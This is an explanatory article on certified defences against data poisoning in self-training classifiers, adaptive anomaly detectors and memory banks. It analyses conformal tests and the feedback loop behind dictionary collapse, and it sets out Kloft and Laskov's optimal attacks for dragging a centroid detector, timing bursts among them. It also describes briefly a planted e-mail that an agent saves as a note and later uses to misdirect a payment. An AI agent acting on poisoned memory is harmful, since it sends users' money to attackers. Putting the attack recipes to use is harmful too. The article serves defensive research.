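# Certified defences against adversarial contamination in self-training and memory banks

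## Learners that keep their own guesses, and what a certificate promises

In self-training, a machine-learning model, or an earlier version of it, assigns labels to unlabelled data, and the model then trains on these pseudo-labels as if they were true. Other systems leave the model unchanged and keep a memory bank of past examples, which they consult when they judge new ones. Both designs save the cost of human labelling and let a system adapt as the world changes. But the data usually come from outside, so whoever supplies them has some influence over how the system judges later data. Research on certified defences seeks admission rules (tests that an unlabelled example must pass before the system stores it or trains on it) that provably limit the damage a supplier can do.

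### Three systems and one cycle

A photo classifier might have a few hundred labelled pictures and a million unlabelled ones from the web. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) describes the leading methods of the time, which guess a label for each unlabelled picture, train on the guess, and guess again with the updated model. One method accepts a guess once the model's confidence reaches 0.95, so if the model labels a fox "dog" with confidence 0.96, it trains on that picture as a dog in the next round.

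An anomaly detector monitors a stream of data, such as card payments, and flags anything out-of-distribution, meaning outside the population it was designed for. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, studies detectors that score each example by its distance to stored ones. Some keep a bank of normal-looking examples, and others keep a dictionary of odd-looking ones. After each batch, the detector adds a fixed fraction of the batch to its store and uses the updated store to score the next batch. With batches of 64 payments and a fraction of one tenth, the dictionary adds the seven oddest payments from every batch, even on days without fraud.

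The last system is an agent, a program in which a language model takes actions such as browsing the web or running commands. Suppose it reads an e-mail saying that a supplier has changed its bank account, saves a note of the change, and retrieves the note three weeks later while paying an invoice. The e-mail then determines which account receives the money, even though the model's weights have not changed.

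All of these systems run the same cycle. The system scores an incoming item against its current weights, bank or notes, and an admission rule uses the score to accept or reject the item. If the item is accepted, the system updates its weights, bank or notes and uses the updated version to score the next item. (In a naive agent, the score may be only the model's judgement that something is worth writing down.) For a memory bank, the natural measure of error is the impurity ρ, the share of entries that the rule admitted wrongly. A bank of 200 entries with 10 wrong ones has ρ = 0.05. Which entries count as wrong depends on what the bank is for. For example, a normal payment does not belong in a dictionary of anomalies, and a fraudulent one does not belong in a bank of normal payments. If a higher ρ makes the next admission more likely to be wrong, mistakes can compound.

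Wrong entries can arise without an attacker. The seven payments from a fraud-free day are errors caused by chance and a crude rule, and ordinary statistics can bound how often such errors occur. Drift is a legitimate change in the normal population. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) gives the example of network traffic, whose profile changes with the time of day. A detector that never updates will start to flag such changes, which is the main reason for letting it learn from the stream. Adversarial contamination consists of items that somebody chose in order to change what the system does later. The contamination rate π is the share of the stream made up of attackers' items and naturally occurring outliers.

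The system lacks the labels that would separate these cases. Balachandran proves that a drift in which extreme normal examples become more common can produce the same unlabelled stream as an influx of outliers that resemble those extremes, so no procedure without labels can distinguish them. An attacker can also target the admission rule's mistakes. If one point in a million wrongly passes, honest error will rarely produce such a point, but an attacker who knows the rule can send only those.

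### What an attacker controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) has published a standard vocabulary for such attacks. Data poisoning means inserting or modifying training examples, and evasion means altering an example given to a trained model. A system that learns from its own stream blurs the distinction, because an example it processes may later become training data. NIST also sorts attackers by how much they know: white-box attackers know everything about the system, black-box attackers know little or nothing beyond its responses to queries, and grey-box attackers fall in between.

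Kloft and Laskov add a distinction from computer security between "write" permission, which allows changes to existing data, and "append" permission, which allows only adding new data. Their attacker has append permission, as does anyone who can send a payment, post a picture or write an e-mail. They also assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current state of the model, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a defence must not depend on keeping its workings secret. This assumption is realistic for their case because somebody who eavesdrops on the same network traffic can train nearly the same model.

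| | Kloft and Laskov | Carlini | Balachandran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of points | unlimited, or a fixed share of traffic | under 1% of the unlabelled set | any number in each batch |
| Content | any | any, but without labels | any |
| Timing | while the detector runs | before training | any place in the stream |
| Knowledge | algorithm, training data, current model | network type, training algorithm, some labelled data | code, full history, reserve |
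| Out of reach | existing data | the labelled set | the reserve; the behaviour of normal points |

The frozen reserve in the last column is a trusted set of examples that the operator collects before deployment and never updates. Balachandran's attacker may read the reserve and send anything, but new normal examples must remain exchangeable with it (bottom row). Roughly, this means that each could pass for another member of the reserve. An attacker who only adds items does not break this condition. One who can hold back ordinary payments, so that mainly the peculiar ones arrive, breaks it without touching a stored example. So does one who slips items into the reserve while the operator is still collecting it. No theorem rules out such attackers, though access controls might.

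### What a certificate bounds

A certificate is a proved bound on the harm that any attacker within a stated threat model can do, whereas a test result covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments cannot establish security, because security concerns events that may happen, however rare they are on average. They propose instead to formalise the learning process and the attack mathematically, state the attacker's constraints, find the best attack under those constraints, and bound what it gains. NIST observes that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack security proofs like those in cryptography, and that many defences are used because they appear to work. Such a defence can fail when someone invents a better attack. A certified defence can fail only if an assumption is false or the proof is wrong, and both can be inspected in advance.

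What a certificate bounds matters a great deal. It can bound the purity of the store, as Balachandran's main theorem does. The theorem shows that when a gate compares candidates only with a frozen reserve, wrong admissions accumulate at a limited rate, however impure the store has already become. It does not show whether the detector catches any fraud.

A certificate on the false-positive rate limits the share of normal examples that a detector flags. It protects ordinary customers from false alarms, but a detector that never flags anything also satisfies it.

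One may want to certify a single prediction of a classifier. Such a certificate could guarantee that a particular picture would have received the same label even if an attacker had inserted any 50 examples into the training data. Another picture may have a certificate that covers more inserted examples, or no certificate at all.

Finally, one can certify the trained parameters. Kloft and Laskov's detector has very few. It stores the centre of the data it has accepted and flags any point farther from the centre than a fixed radius. They measure the attacker's progress by the displacement D, the distance the centre has moved towards the intended attack point, in units of the radius. If D is proven to stay below 0.5, an attack point that began more than 1.5 radii from the centre will still be flagged (own arithmetic), so the bound on the parameters also gives a bound on predictions. For a neural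 network with millions of weights, there is no equally simple way to convert a bound on parameter changes into a bound on predictions.

### Ranking a new example against a reserve of 99

The certificates on purity and on false positives are based on ranks. Suppose the reserve holds m = 99 normal examples, and a fixed scoring function gives stranger examples higher scores. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call a sequence of examples exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but so are some dependent draws, such as those made without replacement from a finite set. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two binary digits that come out as 01 or 10 with probability 3/8 each and as 00 or 11 with probability 1/8 each. The digits tend to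 disagree, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

If a new normal example is exchangeable with the reserve, then its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking, ties aside. The conformal p-value records the place:

p = (1 + number of reserve scores at least as high as the new one) / (m + 1)

A new score above all 99 reserve scores gets p = 1/100, and if five reserve scores are at least as high, p = 6/100. A detector that flags every example with p ≤ α therefore has a false-positive rate of at most α. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this holds for any scoring model. A poor model makes fewer detections, but the false-positive guarantee still holds. The score must treat the reserve and the new example alike, so Bates and colleagues train the model on one part of their clean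 data and compute the reference scores on another. A model trained on the reserve would tend to give it lower scores than new examples.

The p-value is not the probability that the example is normal, though it is easy to misread that way. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are frauds (π = 0.01) and a detector with α = 0.01 catches them all. It will also flag about 99 of the 9,900 normal payments. A dictionary built from everything it flags will then have about 99 wrong entries out of 199, an impurity of about one half, even though the false-positive guarantee holds (own arithmetic). Controlling false positives therefore does not ensure purity. A high p-value does not establish that an example is normal either, since a fraud that closely imitates an ordinary payment gets an ordinary rank.

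For one normal example and a fixed scorer, the attacker's items do not enter the ranking, so it makes no difference what they are. Methods that judge a whole batch jointly need more. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) assumes that the normal examples are exchangeable with the reference data conditional on the outliers, that is, even after one fixes what the outliers are. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses a similar condition, which holds the rest of the batch fixed. An attacker who has read the reserve can spoil this by sending copies of its members: given the copies, one can tell which examples belonged to the reserve, and the symmetry has gone. (The inference is the reference's own, from the definition.)

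An e-value measures evidence on a different scale. It is a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis, here that the example is normal, is true. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, interpret it as the amount returned by a one-unit bet against normality, on terms that are fair or worse for the bettor if the example is normal. By Markov's inequality, a normal example has an e-value of 10 or more at most one time in ten.

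A p-value can be converted to an e-value with a formula such as e = c·p^(c−1), where c is between 0 and 1 and chosen in advance. At c = 0.1, the smallest p-value that 99 scores allow, 1/100, gives an e-value of about 6.3, and p = 1/2 gives about 0.19 (own arithmetic). The conversion weakens the evidence, since the Markov bound turns an e-value of 6.3 back into a p-value of only 0.16. A small reserve also limits how large the e-value can get. With the same c, a rule requiring e ≥ 10 would admit no candidate, however unusual, until the reserve had at least 166 examples.

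E-values help when one combines evidence. All new examples are compared with the same 99 scores, so any peculiarity in those scores affects all their p-values. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence can raise the false alarm rate of Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent p-values to test whether a set contains any outliers. With three new examples for every reserve score, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time, in the limit of large samples. By contrast, the average of several e-values is still an e-value, however they depend on one another.

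The guarantee of a "false-positive rate of at most α" averages over random draws of both the new example and the reserve, but a deployed system draws its reserve only once. With m = 99 and α = 0.01, the detector flags any example that scores above the highest reserve score. If those 99 examples happen to include nothing unusual, the threshold is too low, and it stays too low for every later example because the reserve is frozen. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the realised rate across possible reserves, which here is Beta(1, 99). Its mean is 0.01, as guaranteed, but the rate exceeds 0.01 for 37% of reserves, 0.02 for about 14% and 0.03 for about 5% (own arithmetic from their formula).

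Bates and colleagues construct p-values with a guarantee that holds for a chosen share of reserves, say 90%. These p-values provide weaker evidence. With 1,000 reserve scores, one of their corrections raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to about 0.0046. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) reports the same trade-off in 20 randomised trials, where corrections of this type lowered the worst proportions of false alarms among flagged examples but lost some detections. A larger reserve also helps, but slowly, because the relative spread of the realised false-alarm rate shrinks roughly as 1/√(mα), where m is the reserve size. At α = 0.01, a relative spread of one tenth requires about 10,000 trusted examples.

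## How admission mistakes multiply in a memory bank

Unlike a conformal p-value, which compares a new example with fixed data, an adaptive detector compares it with data the detector took from the stream. One wrong choice can therefore affect the next. Balachandran studies two such detectors, derives an equation for the growth of their errors, and measures its coefficients. The measurements support a feedback loop at some contamination rates, but a simpler cause accounts for most of the damage where it is worst.

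### Two designs and their simplified copies

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed a detector called AdaODD in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. It uses an encoder, a neural network that turns each picture into a list of numbers (its features) so that similar pictures lie close together. The memory bank starts with the features of the training pictures. AdaODD scores a new picture by its average distance to the nearest entries, and stores it as normal or as an outlier if the score is clearly on one side of a threshold. Stored outliers carry extra weight, so later pictures near them are more likely to be classed as outliers too. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, AdaODD missed 16% of outliers at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal pictures, while the best earlier method missed 54%. In these main tests, however, every picture that arrived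 after the threshold was fixed was an outlier, so AdaODD could not store a normal picture as an outlier.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, kept a fixed dictionary of normal features and added a second, changing dictionary of suspected outliers. The second dictionary is a priority queue, a sorted list of limited length. Once the queue is full, a new picture enters only if it looks odder than the least odd entry, which it replaces. The final score rises with similarity to the normal dictionary and falls with similarity to the queue. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (2025) applies the design to graphs, with one changing dictionary for normal examples and another for outliers.

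Balachandran's simplified versions of AdaODD and OODD add a fixed fraction of every batch to memory. The "AdaODD-style" detector adds to a bank of normal examples, and the "OODD-style" detector adds to a dictionary of outliers. The published systems do not use a fixed quota. AdaODD uses thresholds, and OODD ranks candidates against its fixed normal dictionary, so the examples already in its queue do not affect how odd a candidate looks. The results below therefore apply to detectors with a fixed quota, and only partly to the published systems.

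The preprint dates from July 2026, and its sole author promises to release the code once the paper is accepted. As of early October 2026, no revised version, published review or independent replication was known. Readers can check the derivations by hand, but the measurements come only from the author's own runs.

### From counts to a recursion

Suppose the bank holds Nₜ entries after batch t. The detector added nₜ of them from that batch, and wₜ of those were wrong. Before the batch, the bank held ρₜ₋₁Nₜ₋₁ wrong entries. If nothing leaves the bank, the new impurity is

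ρₜ = (ρₜ₋₁Nₜ₋₁ + wₜ) / Nₜ, where Nₜ = Nₜ₋₁ + nₜ.

Subtracting ρₜ₋₁ from both sides gives

ρₜ − ρₜ₋₁ = (nₜ / Nₜ) × (wₜ/nₜ − ρₜ₋₁).

A new batch changes the bank's impurity, the share of its entries that are wrong, by the product of two factors. The first is the newcomers' share of the enlarged bank, which limits how far one batch can move the impurity. The second is the gap between the share of wrong entries among the newcomers and the share already in the bank. If a bank of 200 entries has 10 wrong ones and a batch adds seven entries, three of them wrong, the impurity rises from 0.05 to 13/207, or about 0.063 (own arithmetic).

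The substantive assumption is that the expected share of wrong entries among those newly admitted depends on the bank only through its current impurity, ρ. Balachandran calls the function that gives this share the admission kernel, q(ρ). The expected change in impurity per batch is (nₜ/Nₜ) × (q(ρ) − ρ). On average, impurity rises if the new entries are less pure than the bank and falls if they are purer. It can settle only where q(ρ) = ρ.

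One reason to expect q to rise with ρ is that each wrongly admitted example makes similar mistakes more likely. Suppose an unusual but legitimate payment enters the dictionary of outliers. The next payment like it now lies close to a supposed outlier, so it looks odder and is more likely to enter as well. In a bank of normal examples, a stored fraud makes similar frauds look ordinary, so they are more likely to be admitted too.

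Probability theorists call this kind of process a generalised Pólya urn. In the classic version, one draws a ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour, so early draws affect the odds of later ones. As the bank grows, each batch changes the impurity less, and chance fluctuations average out. Balachandran uses this to prove that the impurity of a growing bank converges, with probability one, to a point where q(ρ) = ρ, provided that these points are isolated and admissions never stop.

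A real bank has a maximum size and discards old entries, so each batch keeps a constant influence and the impurity continues to fluctuate around the equilibrium.

### Where a straight-line kernel settles

The simplest kernel with feedback is a straight line, q(ρ) = a + bρ, capped at 1 because q is a share. The intercept a is the share of admissions that would be wrong if the bank were clean. The slope b measures the feedback, which is how much that share rises per unit of impurity.

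Setting a + bρ = ρ gives the equilibrium

ρ* = a / (1 − b), if b < 1 and a < 1 − b.

The formula a/(1 − b) is the sum of the series a + ab + ab² + … Initial errors occur at rate a and cause further errors at rate ab, which cause others at rate ab², and so on. With a = 0.02, the bank settles at 2% impurity if there is no feedback (b = 0), 4% if b = 0.5, and 20% if b = 0.9. At b = 0.98 the formula gives 1, so the whole bank is eventually wrong (own arithmetic).

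If b reaches 1, then for any positive a, the newcomers' impurity a + bρ exceeds the bank's impurity ρ at every level below the cap, so the bank's impurity climbs to 1. Balachandran therefore compares b with the reproduction number of an epidemic, the average number of new infections that one infection causes. The comparison needs some care, because complete poisoning can also happen when b is below 1, provided a is at least 1 − b. With a = 0.94, a b of 0.06 is enough.

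Feedback also slows a bank's approach to its equilibrium. If a full bank of 700 entries replaces seven per batch, chosen at random, Balachandran's formula implies that the expected gap to the equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − (7/700)(1 − b) with each batch. The gap takes about 71 batches to halve at b = 0.03, but about 693 at b = 0.90 (own arithmetic). A short test of a detector with strong feedback can therefore understate how contaminated the bank will become.

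### S-shaped kernels: jumps and hysteresis

A straight line with a slope below 1 has one equilibrium, which moves smoothly as a and b change. Balachandran proves that an S-shaped kernel can behave differently. Such a kernel is fairly flat when the bank is clean, steep in the middle, and flat again when the bank is mostly wrong, so it can cross the diagonal q(ρ) = ρ three times. The lowest and highest crossings are stable, and the middle one is a tipping point. A bank just below the tipping point drifts back towards the clean state, while a bank just above it drifts towards the dirty one.

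The following kernel is the reference's own example, not a measured one:

q(ρ) = a + 0.8ρ³ / (ρ³ + 0.125).

If the intercept a rises slowly from zero, perhaps because the stream becomes harder to judge, the impurity at first rises gently, reaching about 0.26 when a is about 0.16. There the low equilibrium merges with the tipping point and both disappear, so the next small increase in a sends the impurity to about 0.81. Lowering a to 0.15 does not undo the jump, because the high equilibrium still exists. The bank recovers only when a falls below about 0.092, and the impurity then drops from about 0.58 to about 0.10.

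This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. If an operator stopped whatever had contaminated the bank, that would not clean it. An attacker would need to attack strongly only once and could then maintain the damage with a weaker attack.

The experiments did not test this prediction. Each run held the contamination rate fixed, but a test for hysteresis would have to raise and then lower it within a run, as Balachandran acknowledges. The measured kernels were also close to linear, and linear kernels cannot produce such a jump. The jump and the hysteresis have thus been proved for a kind of kernel that nobody has yet observed in these detectors.

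### The collapse in 96 settings

Balachandran ran the detectors on 96 settings, each combining an encoder, a normal dataset and an outlier dataset. The encoders come from four families: vision models trained on the normal data, general-purpose vision models such as CLIP, text models, and models of document pages. The encoders stayed fixed during the runs, so the experiments do not cover the collapse of models retrained on their own output.

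The outliers made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the stream. They arrived either independently of one another or in bursts (contiguous blocks). The main grid had 3,840 runs, with five random seeds for each combination. The outliers in these runs were examples from another dataset, and no attacker was involved.

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen outlier as odder than a randomly chosen normal example. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Balachandran compares each adaptive detector with a frozen version that never updates.

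In bursty streams with at most 10% outliers, more than 90% of the outlier dictionary ended up being normal data, and the detector lost 0.163 AUROC on average. For outliers that closely resemble normal data, it sometimes did worse than chance. At 1% contamination with bursts, AUROC fell in all 96 settings, by as much as 0.41. The detector also flagged almost nothing, so its false-positive rate fell towards zero, and an operator who watched only for false alarms would have seen no problem.

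Balachandran repeated the full set of runs with five new seeds and the collapse appeared again, but the average loss was 0.114, nearly a third smaller than in the original runs. About 84% of the runs lost accuracy, and the average impurity was 0.93. The new seeds changed the random draws, so the repetition is good evidence that the collapse was not due to chance in sampling. It is weaker evidence that the collapse would occur with other kinds of data, because the encoders and datasets stayed the same.

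Zhang and colleagues had already reported a similar failure while developing AdaODD. They tried a score that compares a picture's distance to normal examples with its distance to outliers. When they supplied real outliers in advance, the average AUROC was 0.998. When the detector had to collect its own low-confidence pictures instead, the average fell to 0.018, so it ranked nearly every outlier as more normal than the normal pictures. They blamed the initially empty store and the normal pictures that later entered it, and dropped this score from the final method.

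Banks of normal examples fared much better. In Balachandran's bursty streams with at most 10% outliers, they lost 0.026 AUROC on average, and 0.028 with the new seeds. The median loss was 0.002. If 99 payments in 100 are legitimate, the most normal-looking tenth of a batch will almost certainly be legitimate too. But most of the oddest-looking tenth will also be legitimate, and admitting those payments as outliers ruins a dictionary of outliers.

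Impurity may not explain the entire 0.163 loss. Balachandran remarks, without giving a figure, that scores based on contrast with an outlier dictionary hurt "when clean". If this refers to a clean dictionary, then part of the loss comes from the scoring method and would remain even if every entry were correct. Adaptation also had little effect on these features, since adding thousands of genuinely normal examples to the normal bank changed the AUROC by less than 0.005.

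### How much of the damage is feedback?

Balachandran attributes the collapse mainly to the loop described above, in which wrong entries attract more wrong entries. The evidence is a fit to 4.3 million admissions to the outlier dictionary, which gives a ≈ 0.05 and b ≈ 0.95. A slope so close to 1 suggests strong feedback, but this fit pools all four contamination rates. An appendix gives separate coefficients for each rate. The last two columns of the table are this report's own calculations.

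| Contamination rate π | Intercept a | Slope b | Impurity without feedback (b = 0) | Equilibrium a/(1 − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

At 1% contamination, where every setting suffered, feedback raises the impurity only from 0.94 to 0.97. A perfectly clean dictionary would still make 94% of its next admissions wrongly. At 10%, by contrast, feedback turns an error rate of 17% into an impurity of 74%, so the loop does most of the damage there. It is strongest at 50% contamination, but the dictionary has so many real outliers to choose from that it stays about four-fifths correct. (This last equilibrium is sensitive to rounding in the coefficients and could lie anywhere between 0.14 and 0.26.)

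The high intercept at 1% follows from the quota. A batch of 64 contains 0.64 outliers on average, so a rule that must admit seven examples from each batch admits at least 6.36 normal ones on average. At least 91% of its admissions are therefore wrong, even if it ranks every example perfectly (own arithmetic).

Bursts of outliers make this worse. At 10% contamination, an average batch has 6.4 outliers, nearly enough to fill the seven places if they arrive evenly. If they arrive in blocks that fill whole batches, nine batches in ten contain no outliers. Even a perfect ranking would then produce 90% wrong admissions, without feedback (own arithmetic). In the appendix, Balachandran attributes the collapse at low contamination to forced admissions from all-normal batches.

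The pooled slope (about 0.95) is much higher than the slope at 1% contamination (0.03) because it mostly reflects the different levels at which streams settle. At equilibrium, the share of wrong admissions equals the impurity, so runs at 1% contamination gather around 0.97 on both measures, while runs at 50% gather around 0.20. A line through these clusters has a slope of about 1, and would have one even if impurity had no influence on admissions within any single run.

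Fitting each of the 96 settings separately does not solve the problem, because each fit still pools the four contamination rates. All 96 slopes fall between 0.929 and 0.959, and Balachandran attributes this uniformity to the fixed-quota rule rather than the encoders. The line's close fit (R² of 0.996 or more in each encoder family) is not strong evidence for feedback either, because points that gather along a diagonal will always fit a line well.

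The pooled slope for the banks of normal examples, 1.006, is not a true reproduction number. If it were, any positive intercept would lead to complete poisoning, but these banks suffered only mild harm. Their slope at 5% contamination is 0.04.

The separate coefficients in the table may have a smaller version of the same problem, because each pair still combines 96 settings and two arrival patterns. A setting with a poor encoder will tend to have both a dirtier dictionary and more wrong admissions, which creates a positive slope even without feedback. The slopes of 0.42 and 0.77 may therefore be too high. Data from within individual runs could settle this, as could planting wrong entries in a dictionary and recording what it admits next.

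Similar doubts apply to the preprint's claim to predict a critical contamination rate in all 96 settings. Balachandran defines this as the lowest rate at which the equilibrium impurity reaches one half. But in the table, impurity is highest at the lowest rate and falls as the rate rises. If a stream contains no outliers, every entry in an outlier dictionary is wrong, so by this definition the critical rate should be zero. The reported value of about 0.01 is the lowest rate in the experiment, and the prediction matches the observation only because both fall there.

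### The missing experiment

The collapse has two possible causes, which need different fixes. If the quota is the cause, the detector should be able to admit nothing. If feedback is the cause, the detector should compare candidates with evidence that its own admissions cannot change. Balachandran's proposed gate, which compares candidates with a frozen reserve, makes both changes.

| | Score depends on the changing bank | Score depends only on frozen data |
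|---|---|---|
| Must admit a share of every batch | Balachandran's two ungated detectors | not tested |
| May admit nothing | not tested | Balachandran's gate |

None of the ablations (experiments that change or remove one part of a system) listed in the preprint fills either empty cell. Several vary the gate's settings, such as its strictness. Another raises the ungated detectors' quota from 5% to 50% of each batch, and the dictionary's average AUROC loss rises from 0.08 to 0.37. Both explanations predict this increase, because a larger quota forces more wrong admissions and gives each batch more influence over the bank.

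The two published systems come close to the empty cells, though neither was tested in the conditions that matter most. OODD resembles the upper right cell. Its admission score depends only on frozen data, but its queue fills up whether or not there are enough real outliers. Yang and colleagues found that normal images accumulated in very large queues and that detection got worse. Feedback on the score cannot explain this result, so it is some evidence that having to fill the queue does harm by itself.

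But an impure dictionary can still be useful. Yang and colleagues tested a shuffled stream of 10,000 normal pictures and 100 outliers, and the AUROC stabilised within the first ten batches. The 100 outliers could fill at most 5% of the 2,048-place queue used in their main experiments with this dataset (own arithmetic). Their score uses only the fifth most similar entry in the outlier dictionary, so a handful of real matches may be enough to identify an outlier.

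AdaODD is nearer to the lower left cell. It has no quota for outliers, but its score depends on a bank that changes. Zhang and colleagues found almost no loss in shuffled mixtures of normal pictures and outliers. On pictures of house numbers, for example, it missed 2.3% of outliers, compared with 2.2% in the main test. But these mixtures contained whole datasets of outliers, so outliers were much more common than in a stream with one in a hundred.

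Allowing a memory bank to admit nothing also helps only if the admission threshold is strict. AdaODD's basic threshold counts 5% of normal pictures as outliers, and the ImageNet experiments used no extra margin for admission. In a stream of 10,000 pictures with 100 outliers, about 495 normal pictures would cross that threshold. Even if the detector caught every outlier, 83% of the entries stored as outliers would be wrong before any feedback began (own arithmetic).

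An experiment to separate the causes would therefore fill both empty cells and keep the expected number of admissions equal across the cells where the detector is allowed to admit nothing. The 1% streams would reveal little about feedback, because a quota of seven in 64 makes at least 91% of admissions wrong whatever the score depends on. The 10% streams would be far more informative. If the measured slope reflects real feedback and freezing the evidence leaves the intercept unchanged, a detector with a quota and a frozen score should settle near an impurity of 0.17 instead of 0.74.

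## Why a fixed reference limits an attacker more than a moving one

Balachandran has not reported such an experiment, but we can calculate the effect of freezing the evidence for a simpler detector. In Kloft and Laskov's centre-based detector, each accepted point pulls the centre slightly towards itself. An attacker can send points that the detector accepts to drag the centre towards a target outside the radius, such as a request that takes over a web server, until the detector accepts the target too. D is again the centre's displacement, measured in radii.

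### The attacker's best step

Suppose the attacker sends every new point. If the centre is the mean of n points and the detector keeps all its data, the next accepted point moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) of the distance between the two. That distance cannot exceed one radius, or the detector would reject the point. The attacker's best choice is therefore a point exactly one radius from the current centre, on the line towards the target, which moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) radii. This gain is the same wherever the centre happens to be, so taking the best step each time also gives the best sequence. After i attack points,

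D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

(The paper's recursion has n + i where the count should be n + i + 1, but the sum and the bound are correct.)

The attacker needs about n(e^D − 1) points to move the centre by D radii. With n = 1,000, that is about 6,389 points for two radii and about 53,600 for four (own arithmetic). The number grows exponentially with D because each new point counts for less as the data accumulate. But legitimate data lose influence in the same way, so the detector gradually stops following changes in normal traffic.

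For this reason, many detectors keep a fixed number of points and discard one for each they add. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the detector discards a copy of the current mean, so a new point always moves the centre by 1/n of the distance between them. The attacker now gains 1/n radii every time:

D = i/n.

A shift of two radii takes 2,000 points and a shift of four takes 4,000. The number of points the attacker needs now grows linearly with distance rather than exponentially, and Kloft and Laskov conclude that such a detector cannot be considered secure against an attacker who controls all the traffic.

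Other ways of choosing what to discard do not solve the problem. Discarding a random point gives the same result on average. Discarding the oldest point is worse for the defender, although Kloft and Laskov call it essentially equivalent. The first points discarded are normal ones, which lie near the original centre, so each replacement shifts the mean by more than 1/n radii. If those points average to the original centre, 1,000 attack points move the centre about 1.72 radii, and about 1,160 move it two (own arithmetic).

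The last rule discards the stored point nearest to the new one, which might preserve the variety of the data. For each stored point, the attacker has to search for the most damaging new point that would replace it. In simulations with 100 stored points and up to 100 dimensions, Kloft and Laskov found that the attacker's progress was still linear, and faster in higher dimensions. In the highest dimensions, this rule did worse than discarding the mean.

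### When normal traffic pulls back

When an attacker sends only some of the traffic, the normal points counteract the attacker's. Kloft and Laskov model this using the fixed window that discards the mean. They assume that each arriving point comes from the attacker with probability ν, independently of the others, and that normal points average to the original centre. The attacker's share ν differs from the contamination rate π, which would also count natural outliers that this model leaves out.

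An attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n radii. An average normal point lies D radii behind the centre and moves it back by D/n. The expected change per arrival is therefore

[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n.

This is positive while D is small and reaches zero at D = ν/(1 − ν). The expected displacement rises towards that level but never passes it, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by only 0.053 radii on average, and one with 10% by 0.111.

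The bound applies to an average, but an attacker needs the centre to be in the right place only once. Fluctuations around that average are small if the window is large. For ν = 0.1 and n = 1,000, Kloft and Laskov's formula gives a long-run standard deviation of at most about 0.025 radii (own arithmetic).

Timing is a more serious weakness. Suppose a site receives 100,000 requests a day and the attacker sends 2,000 of them, or 2%. These requests hardly move the centre if they are spread evenly through the day. But if the attacker sends them one after another during a quiet hour, they move the centre of a 1,000-point window by two radii, because no normal traffic arrives in between to pull it back (own arithmetic). The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes independent arrivals.

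The model also assumes that the detector accepts every normal point, even after the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial. In reality, as the centre moves, some normal points fall outside the radius and are rejected. They no longer pull the centre back, so the attacker can move it faster. If all normal points lie within one radius of the original centre, the detector rejects them all once its centre has moved more than two radii, and nothing then opposes the attacker.

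### Reloading a safe state

Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false-positive rate. If the detector starts to reject more than a share α of normal points, the operator reloads a saved safe state and temporarily switches learning off. (The paper prints the inequality in this rule the wrong way round.) The expected displacement then satisfies

D ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

The formula follows from the same balance of pushes and pulls. Before a reload, the detector accepts at least a share 1 − α of the normal points. Those it rejects are mostly on the far side, so the accepted points may lie slightly ahead of the original centre on average. Because every normal point is within one radius of that centre, rejecting some of them can weaken the backward pull by only a limited amount. At α = 0 the formula reduces to ν/(1 − ν). With ν = 0.1, it gives 0.111 at α = 0, 0.117 at α = 0.005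 and 0.235 at α = 0.1 (own arithmetic).

How soon the alarm sounds depends on how the normal data are distributed. If many normal points lie close to the boundary, a small movement of the centre pushes some of them out. If they are packed tightly around the centre, the centre can move almost a full radius before the detector rejects any of them (own analysis).

The operator also needs to know which rejected points are normal. Kloft and Laskov suggest caching incoming data, for 24 hours for example, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from it. But the cache may contain the attacker's points, and an attacker who wanted to stop the detector from learning could send strange points that look like false alarms. In their experiments they avoided this by measuring the rate on 500 normal requests they had set aside. That set is itself a fixed reference,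 though a small one, since their limit of 0.005 amounts to two or three requests out of 500.

### Twenty exploits against a web server

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 normal web requests recorded at a German research institute and 69 attacks from 20 classes of exploit, generated with the security-testing toolkit Metasploit. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained and set the radius so that the detector flagged one normal request in a thousand.

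The attacks took little effort when the attacker had full control of the traffic. Against a detector with 250 stored requests that discarded the nearest one, the attacker had to overwrite at most 35% of them, or about 88. The centre moved about half as fast as the i/n formula predicts for the simpler discard rule. Kloft and Laskov suggest that the approximations needed to turn ideal attack points into valid requests slowed it down.

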